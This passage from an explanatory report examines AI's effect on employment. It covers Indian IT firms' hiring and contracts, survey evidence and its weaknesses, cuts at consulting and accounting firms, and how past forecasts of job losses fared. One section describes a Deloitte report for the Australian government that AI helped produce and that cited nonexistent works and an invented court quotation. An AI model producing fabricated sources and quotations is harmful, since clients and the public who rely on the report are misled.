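A placebo test supports the link to language models. The economist ran the same comparison around 2016, when cloud computing and earlier AI spread, and found no such fall in hiring. But an earlier study weakens the claim that AI had no effect on Indian hiring before 2022. Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) used vacancies from India's largest jobs website and found that service establishments that hired for AI skills then posted fewer other jobs and offered lower pay for them, above all in managerial and professional work. Both results could be true, because this study covers vacancies across all services and the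 economist's covers headcounts at IT firms.

Job listings also fell after ChatGPT's release. Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites an October 2025 World Bank estimate that they dropped by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgment. The judgment criterion matters because exposure alone would put a software architect and a tester in the same group.

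### What employers say

The most optimistic evidence comes from a survey by ICRIER, an economic research institute in Delhi. For *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) questioned 651 managers and staff at 620 firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI supported the study, and the idea came from conversations with its staff. ICRIER says it accepts no corporate money with a mandate that conflicts with its research agenda.

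In a survey by Mishra and colleagues, 65% of firms said AI had led them to hire fewer workers, 24% said more, and 11% saw no major change. Over the previous two years, 55% had reduced their entry-level staff and 35% had increased it, while 25% had reduced their mid-level staff and 42% had increased it. Only the hiring question was about AI, so the staffing figures include changes made for any reason, including weak demand from abroad.

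Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI has slowed hiring without reducing total employment. The survey had no question about changes in total headcount, so they base the second claim on the Periodic Labour Force Survey, the Indian government's household survey of work. It shows employment in computer programming and related activities rising from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. Those data end more than a year before TCS's cuts and before AI agents were in wide use.

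Each respondent also counts once, whether the firm has 60 employees or 300,000. Among the largest firms by revenue, 60% reported fewer entry-level staff and 20% reported more. Among the smallest, 50% reported fewer and 37% reported more. Large firms employ most of the people, so a result weighted by headcount would probably look worse for entry-level staff than the published one.

#### Does demand rise with exposure?

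The finding that drew most attention is that demand rose most for the occupations that employers rate as most exposed. Respondents rated 14 occupations from 1 to 5 for exposure and said how AI had changed demand for each. Mishra and colleagues turned the answers on demand into a score and fitted a line:

demand = 0.32 × exposure − 0.72

The line explains 51% of the variation between occupations (R² = 0.51). Software developers, application developers and statisticians are high on both scales, while human resources and legal staff are at the bottom of both. The slope is positive for small, medium and large firms separately. If the 14 occupations are treated as independent, the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.51, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But there are several reasons to doubt the obvious interpretation of this relationship.

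The exposure scores are the employers' own opinions, and they seem to measure where these firms use AI more than what AI could do. Respondents put clerks and secretaries below the middle of the scale and legal staff at 2.35, nearly last. The 2023 test by Eloundou and colleagues rates office work almost as exposed as computing. Those scores would move clerks to the right of the chart, next to the programmers, and the line would depend on how much demand for clerks had grown.

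If the ratings do measure use, growth may lead to AI use rather than the other way round. Firms may bring AI first to the work that is growing fastest, because they are short of people there. Mishra and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote.

The slope of the line also depends heavily on three occupations. Statisticians (3.86), human resources staff (2.34) and legal staff (2.35) account for about 80% of the variation in exposure used to estimate it. The other 11 occupations have exposure scores between 2.75 and 3.39, a narrow range on a five-point scale, so the survey provides little evidence about whether exposure matters among them.

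The demand score has another problem. It counts "increased a lot" as 1.5, "increased a little" as 0.5, no change as 0, and any decrease as −1. The table applies this scoring to two invented occupations in which as many firms report a rise as a fall.

| Answers | Score |
|---|---|
| 40% increased a lot, 40% decreased, 20% no change | +0.20 |
| 40% increased a little, 40% decreased, 20% no change | −0.20 |

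Firms could not answer "decreased a lot", so one that dismissed its whole testing team counts the same as one that lost a single tester. Demand for an occupation will therefore appear to be rising when some firms are expanding quickly and others are cutting deeply, which could well be happening in Indian software work.

Other answers in the same survey don't fit the line well. Mishra and colleagues asked which traditional roles and skills the industry was phasing out because of AI, and about 595 people gave usable answers. They named data entry and clerical work 227 times, manual testing 105 times and entry-level programming 95 times. So respondents see demand for software developers rising, yet some say entry-level programming is being phased out. Both can be true if firms want experienced developers rather than beginners, but then the occupation's average hides the beginners' losses. The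 wording may also explain part of the discrepancy, since the question was about the industry rather than the respondent's own firm, and people may find it easier to report cuts at a competitor.

Respondents also named the divisions of their firm that AI had affected most and said how each team's size had changed. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was negative in all ten divisions, ranging from −0.15 to −0.70. Software development, named by 72% of respondents, was among the divisions that shrank least. In 38% of the 1,928 answers about divisions, the team had shrunk while its output had grown. In 11%, the team had grown while its output had fallen.

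Mishra and colleagues interpret this as AI augmenting workers. They explain the gap between divisions by distinguishing profit centres, which sell services to clients, from cost centres such as human resources and finance. A firm that becomes more productive cuts its cost centres first, because they bring in no money, but keeps its programmers and looks for more work to sell. Over time, they argue, lower prices bring in enough new demand for both kinds of division to grow. As with call centres, this depends on how strongly clients respond to price, which the survey did not measure. Asked about the next two years, 44% of respondents expected no major change in their workforce, 28% an increase and 27% a decrease.

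### Jobs in India by exposure, 2018 to 2025

*India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ashoka University, links the Periodic Labour Force Survey for 2018 to 2025 to the exposure indices of Felten and colleagues and of Eloundou and colleagues, which were built without input from employers. Among wage earners outside farming, jobs grew at both ends of the exposure range. The share of India's working-age population in the least exposed fifth of occupations, such as construction labour and cleaning, rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the index. The share in the most exposed fifth rose by 0.6 points, and the share in occupations between the 40th and 80th percentiles of exposure hardly changed.

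Software, database and network professionals gained 2.4 million jobs. Keyboard operators, a group that includes data entry clerks, gained 740,000, although data entry is the work that ICRIER's respondents most often named as shrinking.

These figures rule out a collapse in India's exposed jobs by 2025, but they can't show how much AI slowed growth. The comparison starts more than four years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic, when IT firms hired heavily. An occupation that gained a million jobs by 2022 and then lost 300,000 would show a gain of 700,000. To find an effect of AI, researchers would have to split the period, as the study of the 13 firms does.

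The occupational data also have a break in 2021, when the government changed its classification of occupations. Ahmed and colleagues had to match the old codes to the new ones, and they suspect that many self-employed managers were reclassified as sales workers at about that time. The same could have happened to a smaller number of clerks and technicians.

The government survey also counts people who are missing from the IT firms' headcounts, including those who work at global capability centres, the offices that many foreign companies run in India with their own employees. If a bank ends a contract with Infosys and hires engineers at its own centre in Hyderabad, Infosys loses work, but the number of jobs in India may not fall.

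Ahmed and colleagues checked the two indices against Anthropic's records of Claude usage. Across Indian occupations, the correlation is 0.76 for Felten and colleagues' index and 0.84 for Eloundou and colleagues'. The second correlation is partly circular, because Anthropic's measure draws on Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings. The first is a fairer test and is still high, but none of the three measures uses descriptions of Indian jobs. Ahmed and colleagues call for India to build its own version of O\*NET.

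### Cheaper contracts

Pressure on these firms is easier to see in their contracts than in their headcounts. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that clients want the same work for 25 to 30% less. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients have also begun to reopen contracts before they expire, mostly in software development, testing and application maintenance. Gartner says these renegotiations are becoming more common but are not yet widespread, and that most come from large companies that can measure what AI saves.

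How an IT firm and its client share a saving from AI depends on the type of contract. In the invented example below, five engineers serve one client. Each engineer costs the firm $30,000 a year, and the firm charges the client $50,000 a year for each. AI then allows three engineers to do the work of five.

| Case | Client pays | Firm's wage bill | Left for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
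| Five engineers, before AI | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Client pays by the hour, two engineers on the bench | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Client pays by the hour, the two have left or moved to other work | $150,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Fixed price until the contract expires | $250,000 | $90,000 | $160,000 |
| Fixed price, reopened with a 30% cut | $175,000 | $90,000 | $85,000 |

When AI shortens work billed by the hour, the client gets the whole saving at once, and the firm still has to pay its engineers. On a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps the saving until the client notices. Firms therefore have a reason to use AI on fixed-price contracts first, and Tech Mahindra's managers say they are using more of it on fixed-price and outcome-based work. Clients, in turn, have a reason to reopen fixed-price contracts early. Keeping these savings may also help explain how the large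 firms have held their margins steady while revenue barely grows.

Under an outcome-based contract, the client pays for a result, such as a processed invoice, instead of the effort behind it. Ishwarbharath and colleagues describe two such deals. The German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year of a cloud management contract, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed to split the savings from AI.

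Outcome-based contracts are common in back-office work and rare elsewhere. TCS says that about 80% of its contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now depend on outcomes, and a person familiar with the figure says the share has doubled since late 2023. Cognizant signs 45% of its outsourced back-office contracts on this basis (Malik, 2026, *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*). Across the industry, though, these contracts still bring in a small part of revenue, and Infosys has seen no significant increase. It is much harder to agree on what counts as a good outcome for a software project than to count processed invoices.

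Competition makes the price cuts deeper. Mohit Joshi, Tech Mahindra's chief executive, said some rivals were promising clients productivity gains of 70 to 80% over five to seven years. If that means output per worker, it would have to rise by about 8 to 12% a year. Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. Smaller firms are also taking work from larger ones. In the quarter to June, Persistent's dollar revenue grew by 16% and Coforge's by a third. Some of the stagnation at the top five therefore comes from losing business to Indian competitors, who may have hired people to do the work.

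Some work leaves the industry altogether. Executives told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that customers are using AI to do tasks they used to outsource. An exposure index can't anticipate this because it scores whether AI can do a task, not who will use the AI. A bank whose own staff can fix a program with a coding agent may not need the IT firm's engineer, even if the engineer could have fixed it faster with the same tool.

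Falling prices also make it hard to measure productivity. If an engineer does 40% more work at prices that are 30% lower, revenue per engineer falls by 2%. The study of the 13 firms measures productivity by revenue per worker, so it would miss most of such a gain. This also complicates the debate over whether revenue and headcount still move together. Nitin Rakesh, the chief executive of the IT firm Mphasis, says the two have begun to separate. UnearthInsight's founder, Gaurav Vasu, says the relationship is "largely still linear", since he expects staff numbers to grow by 3 to 4% and revenue by 2 to 4%. Vasu's figures could be right even if each engineer does far more work than before.

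Firms hope new business will replace what they lose. TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, says it has so far. HCLTech's advanced AI services brought in $219 million in the September quarter, up 78% in a year. The brokerage Systematix expects lower prices to weigh on traditional IT services in the near to medium term even as demand for AI projects grows (Webindia123, *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services*, 2026). The rating agency Crisil expects little growth in revenue or headcount this financial year or next (Sangeetha, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*, 2026).

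Revenue can fall well before headcount does, because a price cut takes effect on the day a client signs it, while a firm usually reduces its staff by not replacing people who leave. If AI cut the work on a tenth of a firm's contracts by 40%, the firm would need 4% fewer people. Over the year to September, 12.7% of the staff in Infosys's IT services business resigned. At that rate, the firm could make the reduction in about four months without laying anyone off. Infosys's resignation rate was down from 14.3% a year earlier, however, and the reduction takes longer when fewer people resign.

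## What has happened in consulting?

The largest consulting and accounting firms have kept nearly all their staff worldwide, but several have cut jobs in Britain and the United States, and most of the big accounting firms are hiring fewer graduates. Managers attribute the cuts mostly to weak demand and low staff turnover, and less to AI.

Consultants, accountants and auditors all score high on most exposure indices, so one would expect more automation in consulting. Consultants probably use AI heavily, because junior consultants do much the same desk research as market research analysts, who already use Claude for most of their tasks. In December 2026 McKinsey sent 35,000 employees a personal summary of their AI use that year, according to *麦肯锡为员工推出“2026年度AI报告”，为3.5万名员工总结AI使用情况* (2026), a story on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). Such summaries don't show how much of a client project AI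 does, and firms rarely publish that.

### Who has cut jobs, and what they blame

Of these firms, only Accenture is publicly traded and has to file its results with a regulator. The Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) sell audits and tax advice as well as consulting. They choose which figures to publish in their annual reviews, and their headcounts combine auditors with consultants. McKinsey and BCG belong to their partners and disclose less. 新浪网's *AI重塑咨询* (2026) reports layoffs at McKinsey, but neither firm publishes staff numbers by grade, so outsiders can't check whether the number of junior staff has fallen.

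PwC's workforce shrank by less than 3% between June 2024 and June 2026. The firm had 370,393 employees in June 2024, by its own count, and 364,000 a year later, according to Consulting.us' *PwC grows global revenue by 2.7% to $56.9 billion* (2025). PwC's *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow* (2026) gives "over 360,000" for June 2026. In 2021 the firm pledged to add 100,000 jobs by mid-2026, but it has since dropped that target, as The Irish Times' *PwC abandons headcount target as revenue growth slows* (2025) reports.

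Other firms grew, at least until late 2025. EY added more than 13,000 people in the year to June 2025 (Financial News, *EY revenue rises despite slump in transactions*). Deloitte (2025) said its workforce had grown to over 470,000. Accenture's workforce rose to 784,000 in the quarter to November 2025 (Sharma, 2025, *Accenture Q1 FY26 Results*).

Headcount at PwC's British firm, which includes its Middle East business, fell from 36,000 to about 33,700 in the year to June 2025, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK cuts jobs as revenue growth slows sharply* (2025). PwC's American firm cut about 1,500 jobs in 2025. KPMG put close to 600 British jobs at risk in the spring of 2026 and announced 200 more cuts in September, including some jobs working on AI, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI* (2026).

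PwC's American firm said that too few people were leaving voluntarily. Phillippa O'Connor, the chief people officer of PwC UK, said the British cuts were "much more about the market in the UK" than about AI, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). KPMG told staff it had to "right-size" capacity, which fits almost any cause. Accenture came closest to naming AI when its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in 2025 that the company was letting go of people it couldn't retrain for the skills it needed. None of these statements is strong evidence, because a firm may advertise its own savings to sell AI advice, or play them down to attract the thousands of recruits it needs each year.

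PwC UK's figures support the over-hiring account. In the year to June 2023, its consulting revenue rose 30% and its British headcount grew from about 24,500 to over 26,000, according to City AM's *PwC UK profit drops against backdrop of ‘political and economic upheaval’*. Two years later, the firm's total revenue grew by 0.4%. Ward-Brennan (2026) writes in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* that people who would once have moved on now stay because there are few jobs to move to.

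A fall in staff turnover can cut hiring a great deal, even if AI changes nothing about the work. PwC hired 102,549 people worldwide in the year to June 2024, but its workforce grew by only 6,161, so about 96,400 people, roughly a quarter of the staff, must have left. If a fifth left each year instead, PwC would need about 23,000 fewer recruits a year to stay the same size.

PwC's American chief, Paul Griggs, says the firm is recruiting fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). AI explains whom firms hire better than weak demand does, because weak demand would lower hiring of both groups.

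### Graduate intakes

The four firms use broadly similar AI tools but have cut graduate recruitment in Britain by very different amounts. Over two years KPMG cut its intake by a third, from 1,399 to 942. Deloitte cut by 18%, EY by 11% and PwC by 6%, according to City AM's *PwC shrinks global headcount amid $1.5bn AI drive*. If AI were the main cause, the cuts should be more alike. Each firm's finances and staff turnover probably matter more.

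PwC UK then cut further, from about 1,500 graduate jobs to 1,300. Its senior partner, Marco Amitrano, blamed the economy more than AI and said the number would rise again (SightsIn Plus, *PwC to Boost Graduate Recruitment After Recent Hiring Slowdown*, 2026). In October 2026 he still expected hiring of young people across professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, *PwC chief*, 2026). The firm did not meet its last hiring pledge, so the 2027 intake will be better evidence than his forecast.

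Lorica (2026) reports in *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold* that Capgemini, a French consulting and IT services group, has instead increased its university hiring in the United States tenfold. That can still be a modest number of people if the firm recruited few graduates before, but it shows that a firm selling work highly exposed to AI can decide it needs more beginners.

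### Slower growth, but still growth

Deloitte's revenue rose 3.8% in the year to May 2026, excluding currency effects, after 4.8% the year before, according to Business Quarter's *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift* (2026). PwC's rose 3.5%, up from 2.7%. EY's grew 7% to $57 billion, according to Bramwell's *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026* (2026), but that growth rate is in dollars and so includes currency effects. Deloitte's and PwC's growth rates were about two points higher in dollars, so EY's lead is probably smaller than it looks.

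Deloitte's weak spot was technology consulting, where growth slowed sharply from 4.7% the year before. Business Quarter links the slowdown to AI, which is changing what clients ask for and how consultants work. Technology consulting is the Deloitte business most similar to the Indian IT firms, and it faces the same pressure.

At PwC, tax and legal services grew fastest, by 6.3% on a like-for-like basis, compared with 3.0% for advisory work and 2.6% for auditing and related services. Tax advice is mostly reading, calculating and writing, which language models do well, yet demand for it rose. PwC credits new and more complicated rules, including a global minimum tax on large companies.

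PwC's accounts also allow a rough estimate of the growth in output per employee. Over two years, revenue excluding currency effects rose about 6% and headcount fell by up to 3%, so revenue per person rose by at most 9%. If PwC raised its prices by 3% a year, about the rate of inflation, the real gain was at most around 3% over the two years. As with the Indian IT firms, price cuts would hide part of any gain.

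### The Harvard and BCG experiment

The gains were far bigger in controlled conditions. The best-known trial with consultants is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, a group centred on Harvard Business School that worked with BCG. They randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

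Consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it on tasks within the model's ability, such as developing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers designed another task to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to back, and the spreadsheet data led to the wrong answer unless they also considered interview notes. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

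Whether AI pays off therefore depends on how often consultants take on a task beyond the model without recognising it. If a team does 100 ten-hour tasks at $100 an hour, and ten of them are beyond the model, a 25% saving on the other 90 is worth $22,500. On those ten, the team would get about two more answers wrong than it would without AI. The saving disappears if each extra wrong answer costs more than about $12,000. An error in an internal summary won't cost that much, but wrong advice on an acquisition could cost a client millions.

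The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it can't be used to judge today's tools. The boundary of what AI can do has moved a long way, and an agent can open the spreadsheet and the interview notes by itself, but it is unclear where that boundary now lies for consulting work. Public trials of consultants working with 2026 agents are hard to find, although the firms have the staff and usage records to run them. The nearest substitutes are general tests such as Epoch AI's, in which the newest models still struggled to pick out key findings. That resembles the mistake in the 2023 task, where the decisive fact was in the interview notes.

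### From research to the signature

新浪网 reports that firms can now give AI the research, data analysis and slides that large teams of junior consultants used to work on late into the night. The table extends this to the rest of a typical project, and its entries are rough judgments.

| Task | What AI does | What the client still pays people for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds and summarises published sources | Private data, and choosing what matters |
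| Slides | Drafts most of the deck | Deciding what the deck should argue |
| Modelling | Builds the spreadsheet or code | Defending the assumptions |
| Interviews | Transcribes and summarises | Getting a wary manager to talk |
| Client persuasion | Prepares arguments and likely objections | Trust, and knowing the client's internal politics |
| Signing off | Flags possible errors | Taking responsibility if the work is wrong |

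The first three tasks in the table take up most of a junior consultant's time, and the last three take up most of a partner's. PwC now gives more weight to communication, empathy and resilience when recruiting, which fits the lower half of the table.

The law in most countries requires large companies to have an auditor sign off on their accounts, so a client can't replace the auditor with a chatbot, however good it is. PwC's AI policy also calls for human accountability and review. Its new AI-based audit platform took on its first clients only in July 2026, after the date of the latest headcount figures, so any reduction in the need for junior auditors has yet to appear in published data.

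### A refund in Australia

The firm that signs off on a report also pays for its mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to return money to the Australian government after using AI in a report that cost A$440,000, according to Going Concern, an accounting news site. The report cited nonexistent academic works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Checking 150 references would have taken 25 hours at ten minutes each. At A$200 an hour, that comes to A$5,000, about 1% of the fee. The case shows that a large firm with a reputation to lose can skip even an inexpensive check, perhaps because a fluent draft looks like finished work. It isn't evidence that checking makes AI uneconomic in consulting.

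Faulty analysis is a harder problem than an invented reference because analysis, like market research, can't be checked quickly. Checking it takes experience and uses up part of the time AI saved. One refund also doesn't show how common such errors are, because clients rarely publish the reports they buy and neither side gains by announcing a mistake.

### Why the pyramid depends on the price

A consulting firm earns much of its profit by charging more for junior staff than it pays them, so it is unusually sensitive to clients who want a share of the savings from AI. In the invented example below, a partner runs a project with a manager and four juniors. The firm bills $90,000 for each junior, who is paid $30,000, and $150,000 for the manager, who is paid $60,000. It bills $200,000 for the partner, who is paid from the profit. AI then does the work of two juniors.

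| Case | Client pays | Wages | Left for overheads and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $710,000 | $180,000 | $530,000 |
| Two fewer juniors, same fee | $710,000 | $120,000 | $590,000 |
| Two fewer juniors, fee cut by 8.5% | $650,000 | $120,000 | $530,000 |
| Two fewer juniors, client pays only for the smaller team | $530,000 | $120,000 | $410,000 |

The firm gains only if it keeps the discount below 8.5%. If the client pays only for the people on the project, partners have to sell 29% more projects to earn what they earned before. Even with those extra projects, the firm needs about a third fewer juniors.

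Clients are pushing Accenture and the Big Four for discounts, according to the Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). Firms don't publish the rates they actually charge, so there is no good public measure of how far fees have fallen. Some firms are trying to move away from charging by the hour, as Indian IT firms are with outcome-based contracts. Ted Levine, Capgemini's deputy chief executive for the Americas, talks of such a shift.

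Accenture's CEO, Julie Sweet, calls AI a "tailwind" and says more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the company during the year to August 2026, according to Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*. Operating income rose 39.7% in the last quarter of that year, but this is weak evidence that AI raised profits, because 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026) attributes the jump to restructuring charges a year earlier that did not recur. Revenue grew 6.2%. Accenture aims for mid-single-digit growth over the next two years and expects AI services to help offset pressure on revenue, a more modest claim than Sweet's, according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026).

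### Who will learn to check the work?

Cutting junior staff saves money now but may leave a firm short of managers later. O'Connor says PwC UK considered a version of its staffing plan that cut more junior roles, then asked which skills its managers would need in three to five years and how they would have acquired them. PwC decided not to automate or offshore some routine work, so that trainees learn, for example, to recognise when accounts that a machine would treat as clear-cut need judgment.

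Training graduates is expensive because the firm pays them for work that AI could do more cheaply, and also pays for training that benefits other employers. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) notes that the firms train thousands of graduates a year and know many will leave. They accept this partly because some former trainees later run companies that become clients. All four have recently overhauled their graduate programmes or are doing so now.

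KPMG's smaller intake shows the risk. If 30% of its trainees used to stay long enough to become managers, an intake of 1,399 would produce about 420. KPMG would have to keep 45% of an intake of 942 to produce as many. It might well do so while jobs elsewhere are scarce, which would make the smaller intake a sensible response to low turnover. But if the job market recovers and more trainees leave, the firm will have too few managers and can't retroactively hire the missing trainees.

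O'Connor says a graduate trainee now does what a senior associate did three to five years ago. Formal training has not grown to match. PwC UK reports an average of 102 hours of training a year for associates, its most junior professional grade, down from 108.6 in the year to June 2024. For senior associates, the next grade up, the average fell from 60.9 hours to 41. PwC changed its method between the two sets of figures, which may explain some of the fall, but the average for partners rose.

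Recruits are in a weak position to ask for higher pay. PwC UK received 60,000 applications, up 35% on the year before, for 2,000 entry-level places in its 2026 intake, which probably includes school leavers. Several top firms, including PwC, have frozen starting salaries. With this many applicants, they could do that whether or not AI had taken any of the work.

Firms also disagree about what to look for when hiring. McKinsey has candidates use an AI assistant in some of its tests. PwC UK doesn't because, according to O'Connor, "we can teach people to prompt".

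## How far can forecasts of AI job losses be trusted?

Forecasts based on job characteristics have poorly predicted how many jobs would disappear and how soon. Official projections have been fairly accurate about which occupations would grow or shrink, but extending past trends would have been nearly as accurate.

### Three earlier forecasts

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that employers could move between 22% and 29% of US jobs abroad. Like today's AI exposure indices, his estimate was based on descriptions of occupations. He scored hundreds of occupations from 0 to 100, based on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer if done remotely. Programmers, writers and call-centre agents scored high, while janitors, who have to be in the building they clean, counted as safe. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, a household survey,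 later gave an estimate of about 25%, whether workers or professional coders rated the jobs.

The scores were not good predictors, even though the methods agreed. Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared them with about ten years of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a news report on the same analysis. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15 grew and 11 shrank, and together they lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. Occupations in the next tier gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

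Working from home increased most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do from anywhere, but American firms mostly let Americans do it remotely instead of moving it abroad.

Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, so the finding suited his employer. The comparison also can't show how much faster American programming jobs would have grown without offshoring. More than seven million people in India and the Philippines now work in IT services and outsourcing, largely for foreign clients, so a good deal of work did go abroad.

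In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations, each as a whole, and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Gupta and Kumar report that the share at high risk fell to between 9 and 14% across OECD countries when Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for differences in tasks among people in the same occupation.

Suppose software can do 75% of the average bookkeeper's work, and "high risk" begins at 70%. If the occupation is rated as a whole, every bookkeeper is at high risk. But suppose software can do 92% of the work of six bookkeepers in ten and only 50% of the work of the others, who spend more time with clients. The average is still about 75%, but four in ten bookkeepers are not at high risk.

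Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might be able to do over a loosely defined period of perhaps a decade or two, but many readers took this as a forecast of unemployment. American unemployment was 4.3% in April 2026, so if computers did take over many of those jobs, nearly everyone affected found other work or stopped looking for it.

### Do official projections beat a trend line?

To project employment, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics start from past trends rather than job characteristics. They extend the trends for the occupations in each industry, then adjust the results for developments the historical data don't yet reflect, such as AI.

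The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) describes how the economist Maxim Massenkoff, now at Anthropic, checked the government's job outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s against what happened. The third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57% over two decades (about 2.3% a year), and the third with the worst grew by 12% (about 0.6% a year). Some forecasts were badly wrong, including one from the 1940s that telegraph operators would face no heavy, prolonged layoffs.

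Much of this accuracy came from the trends themselves, though Massenkoff told the programme that the official outlook "wins out a little bit".

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the 2012–22 projections got the direction right for 77% of occupational groups, and that the share was almost 70% in the most recent evaluation. Those percentages are hard to judge because someone who predicted growth for every group would also be right most of the time in a decade when most groups grew.

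The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares its errors with those of a "naïve" model based on occupations' shares of employment. In the 2006–16 comparison, which sorted jobs by the education or training they require, BLS had smaller errors than the naïve model in most categories. The exception among the largest categories was jobs that need only short on-the-job training, where the BLS error was 5.07 and the naïve model's was 5.00. In the 2004–14 comparison, BLS had the smaller error in that category, 4.46 against 5.26.

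Official projections are weakest on the size of changes. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that they underestimate shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS projected 23% growth in the number of data scientists, but it grew by 553%. An index of existing tasks could hardly have predicted this either, since it covers only the work people already do.

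### What the current forecasts assume

The newest forecasts measure different things, so their headline numbers can't be compared directly. The official baseline is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, published in March 2026 by Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, presents the American AI Jobs Risk Index. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions from users of the forecasting website Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued the best-known warning in May 2025.

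| Forecast | Figure for the US | Period | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | Employment up 3.1%, or 5.2 million jobs | 2024 to 2034 | Past trends mostly continue |
| Metaculus | Employment up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035 | From 2025 | AI keeps improving |
| Digital Planet | 9.3 million jobs at risk, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million | Next two to five years | How fast automation spreads |
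| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10 to 20% | Within five years | People who lose jobs don't find others |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Labour force participation down from 62.6% to 55% if AI progresses rapidly | 2025 to 2050 | Firms adopt AI slowly |

#### Digital Planet: the distance along a curve

Digital Planet forecasts 9.3 million job losses, about 6% of the 151 million jobs it analysed. The researchers first estimate, from records of Claude and Microsoft Copilot use, how far AI has already automated each O\*NET task. They then move every task the same distance along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. They chose that distance themselves, and changing it produces the forecast's range of 2.7 to 19.5 million.

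On a standard logistic curve, each unit of distance multiplies the ratio of automated to non-automated work by about 2.7. The table shows the effect on three invented tasks.

| Automated now | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% |

The choice of distance matters greatly for tasks that AI has only begun to take over. Digital Planet identifies 33 occupations, with 4.9 million workers, whose estimated job losses swing from under 10% to over 40%.

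Digital Planet next estimates how many jobs automation will eliminate. If AI takes over an occupation's easier tasks, fewer people are qualified to do the rest, and there is less work to do. Digital Planet enters both changes into a function that David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to employment changes over recent decades. It then lowers the estimates for physical work and sets losses among legislators to zero.

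On average, each additional percentage point of automation reduces employment by 0.75 points. In the earlier call-centre model, where wages are the only cost, that ratio corresponds to a price elasticity of demand of about 0.25. The estimate therefore implies that customers buy little more when AI makes a service cheaper, which may be true for some occupations but probably not for all.

Digital Planet's figure deliberately leaves out new jobs, so it doesn't contradict the official projection of net growth. Both would be right if 9.3 million jobs disappeared by 2034 and employers created 14.5 million others. The researchers call their results "a structured view of plausible futures, not a forecast". In the same summary, they describe "expected American job loss" equal to the economy of Belgium, which readers will probably take as a forecast.

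The speed is also hard to believe for some occupations. In the median scenario, 55% of computer programming jobs disappear within two to five years. A Metaculus forecaster points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had made their work almost obsolete. Programming jobs would have to disappear at least as fast. The estimate may be too high partly because programmers are overrepresented among Claude users.

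Digital Planet notes that Goldman Sachs arrived at a similar baseline of 6 to 7%, with a range of 3 to 14%. This agreement is weak support, since the estimates of offshorable jobs also agreed with one another.

#### Amodei: what happens to people who lose their jobs

Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 20% did not come from a model, but we can estimate the job losses it implies. Anthropic's researchers calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, American unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, 20% unemployment would require about a sixth of all workers to lose their jobs.

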